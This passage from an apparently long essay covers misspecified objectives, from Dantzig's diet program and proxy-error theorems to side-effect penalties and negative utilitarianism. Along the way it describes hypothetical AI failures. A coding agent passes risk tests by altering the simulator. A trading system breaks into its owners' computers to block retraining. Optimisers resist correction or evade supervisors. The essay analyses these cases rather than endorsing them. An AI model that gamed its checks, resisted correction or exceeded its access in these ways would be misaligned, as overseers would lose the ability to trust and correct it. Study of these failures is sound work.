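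When Zampara and colleagues allowed no expected shortfall anywhere in the same model, the average shadow price was €385,321 per megawatt-hour. It fell to €71,605 when they allowed 17,000 megawatt-hours a year across Europe, and to €7,738 when they allowed 191,600. Planners accept some shortfall because few people would pay the first of these prices to avoid a short power cut. Grid operators make similar choices in their daily work. *Setting the Shadow Price Caps and Power Balance Penalties* (2012), from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, provides for maximum shadow prices on network limits and on the balance of supply and demand, with a method that ERCOT's board must approve. Such a maximum turns a constraint into a penalty, because the program may break the limit once obeying it costs more than the maximum.

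### Dantzig's menus

A designer who sets a wrong price has at least thought of the item being priced, but constraints can also be missing because nobody thought of them. *Linear programming* is the standard method for minimising or maximising a sum under constraints. George Dantzig, who invented the main technique for solving such problems, describes a well-known early case of missing constraints in *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990).

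The first large test of the technique, in 1947, was to find the cheapest adequate diet. The economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest mixture, chosen from 77 foods, that would meet nine nutritional requirements, and had found one costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the true minimum, $39.69. Without the nine requirements, the cheapest diet would have been no food. Stigler had noted that the low-cost diets officials recommended were twice the price of his. Perhaps some of the extra money went on things the requirements left out, such as variety.

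In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day and had the program maximise fullness rather than minimise cost. He measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar but otherwise looked reasonable. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so the program counted its entire weight towards fullness.

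Dantzig removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that they did not need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes. The program then recommended two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, it replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients. His wife, Anne, then took over the menus, using some of the computer's better ideas, and he lost 22 pounds.

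The program chose vinegar because of a mistake in the data, but the bouillon cubes met every requirement Dantzig had entered. Those requirements were adequate for people, who avoid very salty food anyway, but not for a program that searched through more than 500 foods. An engineer can fairly say that the system worked, because each absurd menu showed which limit to add next and nobody was harmed. But this relied on someone reading the menu before anyone followed it, and on the problem being obvious, whereas a slightly harmful amount of salt might have gone unnoticed.

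### Why optimisers find the gaps

Optimisers tend to go to the limit of what the rules allow. As LaCroix and Bengio (2020) explain in *Learning from Learning Machines*, a linear problem that has a best solution always has one at a corner of the permitted region, where some constraints are met with nothing to spare. The van optimiser, for example, delivers exactly 450 parcels. LaCroix and Bengio argue similarly that if a company could make more money without a certain law, its best plan is already at the limit of that law, and they take lobbying against regulations as evidence that this is common. When a company is at the limit, a small mistake in where the law sets it changes what the company does.

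LaCroix and Bengio also expect the necessary list of rules to grow, possibly exponentially, as an optimiser gains more options. One reason they give is that a common kind of neural network can be rewritten exactly as a set of simple rules, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the network's size. This is weak evidence about morality, since a much shorter list might reproduce nearly everything useful that the network does. Their other reason seems better. Hand-written rules did much worse than neural networks at tasks such as recognising images, so people evidently know many things that they cannot put into rules. LaCroix and Bengio therefore favour broad principles that people interpret case by case.

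### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues derive their lower bound on the information in a safe objective from a model in which every possible outcome has a true score that reflects what the designer wants. The designer sends the optimiser a limited message about these scores, and the optimiser turns the message into a proxy objective. It then learns how the world works and chooses the plan with the best expected proxy score. The model also covers constraints on outcomes, because a designer can write a constraint into the proxy as a very low score for every outcome that breaks it.

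They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result from acting with no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes, like the untrained robot that falls over. The second is the best result from skilfully pursuing an objective that contains no information about those wishes. They are interested in worlds where the second is far worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

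In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *s* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* the required chance of a safe result, and *a* the chance that any particular outcome is attainable. The message must then contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))] bits.

The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*a* accounts for the alternatives that a designer must supply in case a safe outcome cannot be reached.

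Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, the designer wants at least a 50 per cent chance of safety, and one outcome in a million is attainable. The term in brackets is then about 2.3, so the message needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Many photo files are larger than that, so the formula alone does not make safe objectives impractical. The much larger estimates come from the example of the coding agent on the electricity grid, where an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one such record might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them.

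The brackets reach terabytes only if safe records are extremely rare among all possible records. They may well be, because most possible records are gibberish. But a designer could tell a person in one short sentence to ignore gibberish. That doesn't help in the theorem, where someone who learns that one string of gibberish is worthless learns nothing about the next.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the message would still be huge if the optimiser could generalise within known groups of similar outcomes. Their reason is that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a whole group may be no easier to reach than one of its members. That assumption seems doubtful for the vans. No planner could bring about one exact record of every van's position and every customer's doorbell, but the group of outcomes in which 450 parcels arrive by evening is attainable on almost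 any working day. If a group's chance of being attainable is 95 per cent instead of one in a million, the factor 1/*a* falls from a million to about 1.05.

The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what the world makes possible. But people adjust their wishes to their circumstances, and they have built grids and delivery firms because they wanted what these could provide. The theorem therefore proves most about an optimiser whose abilities take it far from anything people have arranged or thought about, and much less about a program that plans next week's deliveries.

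The grid example is persuasive even without the theorem. The coding agent, which loosens safety thresholds to reduce outages, must also keep its code passing simulation tests meant to measure risk. It passes them by changing the simulator. The designer did think to constrain risk, but the agent could alter the simulator used to check it, as the van program could alter the scanners. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out any particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to identify beforehand.

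### Limiting how hard the optimiser pushes

Marklund and colleagues show that a weaker optimiser can do some good with almost no information. Their optimiser starts with a set of plans that look equally good to someone who knows nothing, and gives each the same probability. It then shifts probability towards plans with better proxy scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, sets how much the proxy score counts relative to that penalty. Each plan ends up with a weight proportional to e^(λ × score).

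Suppose there are a million starting plans for the fleet. Half save £10 a day by inflating the tyres correctly, nearly all the others save nothing, and one, whose effect nobody could have predicted, saves £1,000 a day by immobilising every van. At an optimisation pressure of 0.005 per pound, the optimiser chooses the disastrous plan about once in 7,000 times. Doubling the pressure raises this to about once in 50, and doubling it again makes the disaster almost certain. The useful range of pressures can therefore be narrow, and the gains within it can be small. At 0.005, the chance of choosing a plan that inflates the tyres correctly is about 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under no pressure at all.

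The theorem guarantees that some combination of proxy and pressure improves on the starting mixture, provided some starting plans really are better than others. It doesn't say how large the improvement is or how to find the right pressure. Two common ways to limit pressure, according to Marklund and colleagues, are keeping a trained model close to the model it started from and stopping training early. Since both also limit what a system can achieve, the researchers would prefer a system that keeps learning what people want while it works. It could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and people could correct it as they watched. Their lower bound doesn't cover such a system, because the bound assumes an objective fixed in advance.

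### Nearly right everywhere

A much more favourable result holds for objectives that are only slightly wrong. Let *T*(*x*) be the true cost of a plan *x*, counting everything people care about, and let *P*(*x*) be its cost according to the proxy. If the two differ by at most ε on every feasible plan, then the plan with the lowest proxy cost has a true cost at most 2ε above the lowest achievable.

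The proof takes one line. Let *p* be the plan with the lowest proxy cost and *t* the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

*T*(*p*) ≤ *P*(*p*) + ε ≤ *P*(*t*) + ε ≤ *T*(*t*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no plan has a lower proxy cost than *p*. The proof does not depend on how many plans there are or how well the optimiser searches them, so even a superintelligence with such an objective would lose at most 2ε.

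Suppose the van firm truly wants profit and the proxy is cost. The proxy's error comes from ignoring income, which ranges from nothing to £547,500 a year. Subtracting a fixed sum from the cost of every plan doesn't change which is cheapest, so the firm can subtract £273,750, half the maximum income. The error is then at most £273,750 in either direction, and the bound allows a loss of up to £547,500. The actual loss from scrapping everything is £257,250, the difference between a profit of £237,250 and a loss of £20,000.

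If the firm must also deliver 450 parcels a day, every feasible plan keeps at least five vans. Income then lies between £273,750 and £547,500, so with a suitable fixed sum the error is at most £136,875 and the bound falls to £273,750. The cheapest plan runs five vans with the usual 15 per cent saving and makes £108,625, which is £128,625 less than the best plan. The rule halves both the bound and the loss without listing any harms, because it removes the plans for which cost is the worst guide to profit. The best argument for constraints on outcomes is that a list of them can be incomplete and still be good enough, provided the objective is fairly accurate for the plans that remain.

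But the condition must hold on every feasible plan, including those nobody has imagined. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that are accurate on nearly all outcomes. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives true value to its lowest possible level.

One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet an optimiser chooses that setting every time. Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy with a single error can be catastrophic whenever people rate no outcome as perfect and do not value all outcomes equally. Here the ε in the earlier bound is 1, the entire range of possible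 values, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The situation improves if several outcomes are perfect, because the proxy must also underrate all of them to be catastrophic. If 30 of 100 outcomes are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 31, as long as people also distinguish better from worse among the other 70. But a proxy that isn't catastrophic in this strict sense may still lead to a poor outcome.

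If outcomes vary continuously, a proxy can be catastrophic at any level of accuracy short of perfection. Cross and colleagues allow small errors everywhere and large errors in a region that a test would rarely sample. They then construct a proxy that closely follows the true values, except for a thin spike at the worst outcome. If the spike covers one outcome in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

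Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist, and they describe the spiked one as not particularly natural. Their theorem does not show that training is likely to produce it. The risk depends on how often real training leaves large errors in places that tests seldom reach, and on whether the optimiser can reach those places.

They also consider proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly, whereas the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leave something out. Suppose a restaurant's budget allows any combination of customer satisfaction and meals served whose squares add up to at most 100. People value satisfaction twice as much as meals, so their best combination is about 8.9 of satisfaction and 4.5 of meals, worth 22.4. An optimiser with the weights reversed chooses 4.5 and 8.9, worth 17.9 to people, which is a moderate loss of a fifth.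 If it instead weighs meals 100 times as heavily as satisfaction, it gives up nearly all the satisfaction, and the result is worth only about 10.2. Even then, no other combination within the budget would give people more of one without less of the other.

### Penalties on side effects

A designer who can't list every harm might penalise change in general. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a method that measures how much an action alters what the optimiser could do next. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. The score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is then

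*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the ordinary reward, *Q*ᵢ is how well the optimiser could pursue auxiliary goal *i* afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose scrapping a van earns 30 points. It also lowers the optimiser's ability to move furniture from 100 to 40 and its ability to give driving lessons from 80 to 60, an average change of 40. With λ at 1, scrapping scores −10 and the optimiser keeps the van, although the firm never mentioned furniture or lessons. With λ at 0.5, scrapping scores 10 and the optimiser scraps it, so the designer again has to choose the right value, this time for λ. In Turner's earlier research, which used small simulated worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made an agent avoid irreversible changes while it still pursued its main task. In a typical test, the agent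 has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it can't be retrieved.

Turner and colleagues explain why this might be sensible by imagining that the designer will reveal the true objective later. Until then, the best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of objectives afterwards. A manager who asks for savings today may ask for deliveries tomorrow, which the optimiser could not make if it had scrapped the fleet. But Turner and colleagues warn that an optimiser that values its own abilities may also prevent people from correcting it. The formula above partly guards against this by penalising gains in ability as well as losses.

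Minimising *all* side effects could give the optimiser a reason to stop people from changing anything, if the penalty counts every difference from how the world was on the day the optimiser started. The penalty would then rise whenever the manager bought another van or a customer moved house, even though the optimiser had done neither. A program with enough power could lower its penalty by preventing both.

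A better comparison is with the world in which the optimiser does nothing. The customer moves house in both worlds, so the move no longer counts. But suppose the optimiser saves £150 a day and the manager spends the money on a new depot. There would have been no depot without the savings, so it counts as a side effect, and the optimiser has a reason to prevent the manager from building it. If the penalty covered every later consequence of the optimiser's work, savings that nobody could use would incur the smallest penalty.

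The formula that Turner and colleagues describe avoids part of this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the optimiser has no reason to undo effects it has already had. But the formula measures only changes in the optimiser's own abilities, and dismissing a driver whose work it never needs may not change those. Doing nothing can also be harmful. For a program steering a van round a bend, it means letting go of the wheel, so an ordinary turn can count as a large side effect.

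## Minimising suffering, and rules that limit the means

Moral philosophers discussed a version of the argument about expenses, with suffering in place of money, long before AI researchers did. It began with *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper's wartime defence of liberal politics. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, had aimed for the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Popper suggested aiming instead for the least avoidable suffering for all. Philosophers call the view that only this aim matters *negative utilitarianism*.

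In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the paper Muehlhauser and Helm credited, R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People now alive are certain to suffer somewhat before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If only suffering counts, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon, yet nearly everyone would call the act wicked.

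Even a painful killing can reduce total suffering. Smart noted that most people will suffer far more from future toothache and illness than they would from the brief misery of a stiletto in the back. Similarly, scrapping a van can cost less than maintaining it, even after paying the scrapyard's fee. Killing would cause other suffering, such as when families lose a breadwinner, but the state could control that by licensing murders.

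Ingemar Hedenius had published the same argument in Swedish three years earlier and aimed it at his own theory. According to *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019), Hedenius believed that good things count but cannot make up for certain evils. His version shows that counting happiness does not always stop a theory from favouring an empty world. If no amount of happiness can make up for one case of torture, a happy world in which one more such case will occur ranks below an empty one.

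Popper had two other principles, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny", and a ruler who kills everyone looks like a tyrant. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one alive to be miserable. Even if the principles mattered apart from their effect on suffering, anyone serious about reducing suffering should override them here. But this assumes that the rule against tyranny can be weighed against suffering. If it is a side constraint, the ruler may not use the weapon, however much suffering it would prevent.

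### Accepting the conclusion, or calling it impractical

A negative utilitarian can accept that killing everyone would be right. Knutsson argues that this is less outrageous than it sounds, because life on Earth goes badly for most creatures that can feel. Many wild animals have large numbers of young, most of which die early. An agricultural economist and an animal welfare expert scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10, and gave caged laying hens −8 and −7 respectively. But they gave chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, so the scores are imprecise. If suffering does outweigh happiness, ordinary utilitarians would have to use the weapon too.

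Knutsson also denies that anyone's well-being is ever positive. When he looks back on his major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief, and nothing he would place above neutral. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and is unsure what more anyone could say to settle the question. His better argument is that people accept some killing to prevent harm, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to attack a crowd, but hardly anyone accepts killing to create more happiness.

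According to other replies, using the weapon would minimise suffering in the story, but nothing like it would do so in practice. Killing only humans would leave room for more wild animals to suffer, with nobody to help them, and even if every creature that can feel died, others could evolve. People with unpopular aims also tend to achieve more by compromise than by violence. Knutsson thinks a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that an artificial intelligence that killed everyone might spread through space and create many more beings that suffer.

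These considerations may well stop any actual person who shares Popper's aim. But they concern the harm done by removal and the risk that it fails, so they weaken as the weapon improves. Some also favour removal, since an extinct humanity could not take suffering to other planets.

The killing would still be right by negative utilitarianism's own test, even if the best character for most people to develop is one incapable of mass murder. Pointing to that character therefore does little to defend the theory. Knutsson adds that a different character might be best, by the same test, for a president or dictator who could carry out the killing.

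### Killing everyone to make room

Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians could condemn the ruler by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. Counting happiness works like the profit objective, which kept the vans on the road. But a profit maximiser also replaces a good van when a better one is available. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described the parallel problem for utilitarians, who cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. Knutsson points out that if the replacements would be any happier in total, killing everyone becomes the right act for a utilitarian, even in a paradise where nobody suffers.

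Suppose a ruler has three options:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create replacements | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

A negative utilitarian ruler, who aims only to minimise suffering, would favour killing everyone, while a ruler who maximises happiness minus suffering would favour killing everyone and creating replacements. If the only options were leaving people alone and replacing them, the negative utilitarian would be the safer ruler, because the replacements suffer more than the people they replace.

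Knutsson concludes that elimination is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. That seems right, but it is no defence of either theory against someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong whether or not happy beings replace them. An ordinary utilitarian might add that it is easier to obtain a weapon than to obtain one and also create billions of happy replacements. Knutsson doubts this, because an AI capable of killing everyone might also be able to create new minds, but he does not claim to have settled which situation is more likely.

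Minimising and ranking by a total seem to cause different problems. An empty world does best when the objective is to minimise something that only living creatures produce. Maximising happiness minus suffering removes that advantage, but people are still replaceable, because a total measures how much happiness and suffering there is, not whose it is or how it came about, so a killing matters only through its effect on the total. Adding other goods to the total doesn't solve this. In another of Knutsson's examples, a theory that values beauty and courage as well as well-being could favour a courageous act of destroying the world to replace it with a more beautiful one.

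### Why nothing can tie with a perfect life

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige gave a reason for thinking that an empty world lacks nothing. In a 1998 essay, he defended *antifrustrationism*, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal. What matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. To illustrate this, suppose a shop secretly gives its customers a pill that makes them long for a red umbrella, then hands each of them a red umbrella. Everyone has what they want, but it is hard to see what good the shop has done them.

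On a simple scale, a frustrated preference scores −1, and a satisfied or absent one scores 0. Somebody with 1,000 preferences, all satisfied, scores 0, the same as somebody who never existed. If one preference is frustrated, the score is −1, which is worse than never existing. Nobody gets everything they want, so in practice an empty world always scores higher than a populated one.

This does not immediately justify the ruler. Fehige's view ranks worlds but does not by itself require anyone to bring about the best one. Killing people who want to live also frustrates their wishes, although letting humanity continue for long enough would frustrate more. Suppose killing a person frustrates 50 wishes, while a person who lives out their life has 10 frustrated wishes. If all generations are the same size, killing everyone scores worse when humanity has fewer than five generations left, including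 the present one, and better when it has more than five.

In Fehige's view, people should satisfy the wishes of those who exist, but have no obligation to create new people with satisfied wishes. Creating a satisfied person adds nothing to the score, so this view does remove one motive for killing, which is to replace people with happier ones.

### Nozick's side constraints

The term *side constraint* comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a sheriff can prevent a riot that would kill five innocent people by framing and executing one innocent person. If the sheriff's goal is to minimise violations of the right to life, the execution should go ahead, because it results in one violation instead of five. If the right is a side constraint, the sheriff may not kill the innocent person, even to prevent more killings.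 According to Pomona College's course notes on Nozick, the sheriff then faces no dilemma, because the sheriff has a duty not to kill but no duty to save the five.

Theories with such rules are *deontological*. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tests for them by asking whether they would have someone do a forbidden thing once to prevent it from happening several times. The test also applies within a single life. If lying now is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, a side constraint still forbids lying now.

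The difference matters for elimination, because a ruler who minimised rights violations might still use the weapon. Suppose people suffer an average of three violations each in a lifetime, mostly thefts and frauds. Killing everyone would violate one right per person, but it would prevent the other three and all the violations that later generations would have suffered. Even if a killing counted as much as a thousand thefts, killing everyone would still minimise violations if humanity would otherwise have survived long enough.

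Nozick preferred side constraints because of the "underlying Kantian principle that individuals are ends and not merely means" (quoted in Taylor, *A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership*). A person may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache. Nozick asked why one person should not similarly bear a burden to spare someone else a greater one. He answered that society is not a larger person who feels both the pain and the relief, so the only result is that one individual is worse off and another is better off.

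The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that utilitarians need not believe in any such larger person. They can hold that keeping net harm low is rational, and that the visit to the dentist is the special case in which one person bears all the harm. To resist this, Nozick must hold that harms add up within a life but not between lives. Even then he needs a further argument, because it may be permissible to impose a loss on one person even if another's gain does not make up for it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might show that killing needs a much stronger justification than a slightly better total, but not that nothing could ever justify it.

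Side constraints of Nozick's kind also leave many peaceful forms of elimination open, because they forbid doing certain things to people but do not require doing anything for them. Doing nothing satisfies all of them. A hospital that minimised its costs under these constraints could not kill its patients, but it could stop admitting new ones. The van firm could dismiss all its drivers with proper notice, whereas a requirement to make deliveries would have kept some of them at work.

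### Absolute rules and uncertainty

Rules against killing also have to cover cases where nobody knows whether an act will kill. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolute rules cannot handle such cases well. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three policies that an absolutist might adopt:

- *Accept no risk of breaking the rule.* Driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian, so nobody may drive. Almost any act carries some risk, so the rule paralyses people.
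- *Forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule.* Almost nothing is certain, so the rule hardly ever applies.
- *Forbid acts whose risk is above a threshold.* This is more sensible, but it gives strange results when risks add up.

Smith and Jackson's example has two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The rule permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing the danger by accident, and nobody knows whether either skier is acting deliberately. Suppose the rule is taken to forbid an act when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is acceptable, but shooting both breaks the rule, because the chance that at least one is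 innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent.

Judging each shot separately gives an odd result if a good enough marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, because firing two bullets might be acceptable when firing one was not. Courts face the same problem over millions of trials. As Huemer points out, even with a very cautious standard of proof they will almost certainly convict someone innocent, so a limit on the total risk would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice.

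Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to the risk each individual faces. That permits both shots, since neither skier has more than an 8 per cent chance of being wronged. Huemer objects with a wartime example, again with a threshold of 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, which would kill a million civilians. Each civilian in the ten cities faces a 10 per cent risk, so the individual threshold permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the man.

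Tarsney addresses a different complaint, that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If there was no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above both of these outcomes, and breaking one ranks below both. If the chance of a promise is 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Statisticians call this *stochastic dominance*, and choosing the dominated option is hard to justify. At 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, against 49 per cent for painting, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold in simple cases is therefore one half.

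A judge who convicted people with a 49 per cent chance of innocence would be dangerous, and Tarsney presents the result as a minimum that other principles may make stricter. His treatment of the skiers also has a drawback. He counts the single bullet as two choices when the marksman could have shot the skiers separately, but if the only available shot would hit both, it is one choice and the rule may forbid it.

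The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a way to keep a rule strict but not paralysing by putting an upper bound on the utility of the good that competes with it. Suppose saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never worthwhile, but a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing someone can be, if it saves enough lives. The drawback is that once the total is near 100, saving another million people adds almost nothing.

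This drawback matters less for expenses, because savings already have a limit. The ten vans cost £365,000 a year, so an optimiser that counts a death as £100 million will not do something certain to kill a person just to save a year's upkeep. It will accept a risk of death of up to about one in 270 to save the whole sum. That may be far too high, but putting a larger figure on a death would lower it. Although the figure is meant to protect people, it also gives the optimiser another reason to scrap the vans, since only vans on the road can run someone over. If each van has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone each day, including that risk doubles its daily cost from £100 to £200.

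### Preferences over actions

Engineers can give an AI system something like a side constraint by having it score its actions as well as their results. Maximising a utility function does not rule out such a constraint, because the function can score a whole history, including what the system did. Many writers on AI safety have nonetheless assumed that a capable system would not keep the constraint. They reason that it must maximise some utility function, since inconsistent choices would let others exploit it, and that it will therefore try to reshape the world. The second claim does not follow from the first, because even a robot that only twitches maximises a function that values twitching.

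A hypothetical trading system consults a profit-maximising program. If the program's best trade is legal, the system makes it. If that trade is illegal, the system makes no trade. The system scores 1 for following this policy and 0 for anything else, however much money is at stake.

This is more cautious than maximising profit within the law. Suppose the best trade would make £900 but uses inside information, while the best legal trade makes £850 and is only just within the rules. An ordinary constrained optimiser takes the £850, and a small mistake about the rules would lead it to break the law. The cautious system doesn't trade that day and earns nothing. If this happens on ten of the year's 250 trading days, and all days are equally profitable, it loses 4 per cent of its profit. But a cleverer program might find an illegal trade that beats the legal ones every day, in which case the system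 would never trade.

It would also have to decide how sure to be that a trade is legal. If it accepted any trade with less than a 1 per cent chance of being illegal, it could make 500 trades that each had an independent 0.9 per cent chance, and would then have about a 99 per cent chance of breaking the law at least once. Engineers can set a stricter threshold for a trader than for the marksman watching the skiers, because declining a trade usually hurts no one, while the marksman's inaction could.

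The scoring also matters, because a system that earns a point at every step gains by running for longer, like the robot on the grid. Scoring 0 for following the policy and −1 for breaking it removes that incentive, but if the scores are added up over time, the system can gain by breaking the policy now to prevent more violations later. Suppose the owners plan to retrain the system to ignore the law, after which it would make five illegal trades. Breaking into their computers now to prevent the retraining would lose it 1 point but prevent it from losing 5. Such a system minimises its own violations, so it fails Tarsney's test. To have a true side constraint, it must reject a forbidden action without considering what later violations the action would prevent.

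The training method MONA removes some of the incentive to scheme in this way. It bases the reward for each step only on that step's result and a supervisor's judgement of the action, so the system gets no reward for working towards a later result unless the supervisor approves of the steps.

### Whether such preferences would last

Developers have commercial reasons to build systems with limits. A company would not want a bookkeeping agent that might empty its accounts for a good cause, even if the agent shared the company's values, because the agent could miscalculate. A system with limits can still be powerful. The best chess programs choose only among legal moves, so they never try to hack an opponent's computer, and they beat every human player.

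If training on rules proved difficult, engineers could first train an unconstrained system and then train another to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. This would roughly double the cost of training, which is expensive but not prohibitive. The method is safe only if the unconstrained system can do no serious harm in the meantime, so it suits systems of about human ability better than a superintelligence.

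Training may still favour outcomes over actions because outcomes are easier to score. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Supervisors may fail to recognise deception by a system more capable than they are. Developers who believe they are in a race may stop spending resources on limits, or hand so much of the research to AI that nobody checks whether the next generation of systems keeps them.

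The chess program is only modest evidence here, because it cannot act outside the game. A broader system might find loopholes or build a successor without the rule. Whether it would try probably depends on how the rule fits with its other aims. People look for ways round a rule that every purchase needs three signatures, but they seldom look for ways round being kind to someone they love. A system that pursues profit and has a separate rule against illegal trades gains by getting rid of the rule. The system that values only following its policy has no separate aim of making a profit, so it gains nothing by breaking the law. Both might make the same trades in every test, in which case developers would have to examine their internal workings to tell them apart.

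## Whether a capable system would take the instruction literally

If a firm tells a human fleet manager to spend as little as possible on the vans, the manager doesn't scrap them, even without a rule against it, because the manager knows they are there to deliver parcels. A system able to sell ten vans, cancel their insurance and end the drivers' contracts would have to know a lot about firms, and it could hardly learn all that without learning what vans are for. So perhaps any system able to get rid of the vans would know that it shouldn't.

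Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 to a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in which a superintelligence trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. He said the story requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued similarly that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence.

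Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turns the objection into an argument about consistency. The nanny is a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that any capable system knows that its information may be out of date, that abstract terms have imprecise meanings and that it has to cut its searches short. The story works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care when its programmers say the drip plan shows a fault in the machine's design. This reply assumes that nothing can make the system doubt its reasoning once it has reached a conclusion, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were not would contradict itself, and Loosemore expects it to notice this and redesign itself.

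Loosemore also objects to the design of the machines in these stories, which store explicit goal statements and calculate which action best satisfies them. Nobody has built a general intelligence that way. In the alternative Loosemore describes, a huge number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Humans were the only working examples in 2014. In such a system, "spend as little as possible" would be one influence among thousands, alongside everything the system knew about customers and drivers. This point holds up better today than the one about contradiction, because today's leading systems are neural networks, which are closer to Loosemore's alternative than to a list of logical statements.

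### Knowing what someone meant

In reply, Bostrom grants that the machine may understand what its programmers meant. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that the IEET commentary quotes, he considers a machine whose final goal is to make people happy. It may know that its programmers had something else in mind, but its goal is not to do what they intended, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally", as a means to making people happy.

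Suppose, in the van example, that the fleet program is certain the manager wants to keep the vans. The manager's wishes aren't counted in either the £310,250 bill for careful saving or the £20,000 bill for scrapping, so they affect the program's choice only because the manager might block the sale. If the program asks first, the manager will refuse. The better the program understands the manager, the more certain it is that asking would add £290,250 to the bill.

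People can also understand an intention without adopting it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), gives the example of contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

This also answers much of Loosemore's point about fallibility. A reader commenting under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggests that the real issue is "goal infallibility". A machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still never conclude that its goal was mistaken, because it does not treat the goal as a belief that evidence could refute.

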